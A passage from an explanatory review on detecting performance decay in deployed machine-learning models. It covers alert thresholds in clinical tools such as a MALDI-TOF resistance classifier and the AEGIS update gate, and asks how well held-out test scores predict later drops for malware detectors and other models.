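Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists four signals clinical teams can follow: the distributions of inputs and predictions, the importance of each feature, and the outcomes themselves. Regulators in the United States and Europe ask for monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline, and many health systems lack the staff and software to monitor models routinely.

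Staff time is also the constraint at Ericsson, according to Pham and colleagues. The experts there want to label a few examples in one sitting, at a time they choose, but the leading method that needs only some labels requires them one by one as the stream arrives. In earlier tests, that method required 5% of the labels on average and up to 100%. The teams also want a detector that works with the model they already have, because few are willing to replace a model that suits their task.

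Some teams publish exact rules for their alerts. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a tool that recognises antibiotic-resistant bacteria from laboratory spectra. It raises an alert if recall falls below 0.55, specificity below 0.90, accuracy below 0.85 or MCC below 0.50. The team retrains the model every six months and after any alert. But these limits are the values the tool achieved on its latest monitoring data. If nothing changes, each new estimate has roughly an even chance of falling below its limit, so most alerts will be false. With 50 resistant samples, the standard error of recall is 0.07, so a limit that allowed for it would have to be well below 0.55. False alerts do limited harm, because a retrained model replaces the old one only if its AUC on recent data is at least as high.

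κ appears in *AEGIS*, a system for deciding whether a hospital may release an updated model. Its developers tested it on recorded sepsis data and plotted κ and MCC for each of 11 versions. The limits for rejecting or reviewing a version, however, apply to sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, with a separate limit for drift in the inputs. That seems a sensible division, since κ also moves with the frequency of sepsis.

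*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends looking for the cause of an alarm before retraining. A new scanner or staining method can make a model fail, and retraining on the faulty images might hide the fault.

### What a held-out score predicted

In these records, a model's held-out test score was a poor guide to how much its performance would later drop. The malware detector's κ fell from 0.95 to 0.25 within three years. The Hong Kong model started with an AUC below 0.9, and using data nine years older lowered that by less than 0.03. The results differ because the two subjects change at different speeds, which a test on data from the training period cannot measure.

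Held-out scores were better at predicting which model would do best later. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust, but in their own figures it also often remained the most accurate. On the yearbook portraits, the convolutional network lost twice as many points as the simplest network but was still 17 points ahead on later years. In predicting star ratings for Amazon reviews, the networks that read words in order had the lowest error at first and the largest increase. Their error averaged about 0.82 over later periods, against 0.84 or more for the network that ignored word order, though the order reversed in the most distant years. The ranking was less reliable on the Transcendent malware data, where MalScan was the weakest of the three detectors in the first three tests and the strongest in the fourth.

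A test on later data is more informative than a random split, but a single such test can also mislead. The LAMDA detector's recall fell from 98% to 80% on apps from 2016. Someone who saw only that result might have planned for a similar loss each year, but in 2017 recall was 19%.
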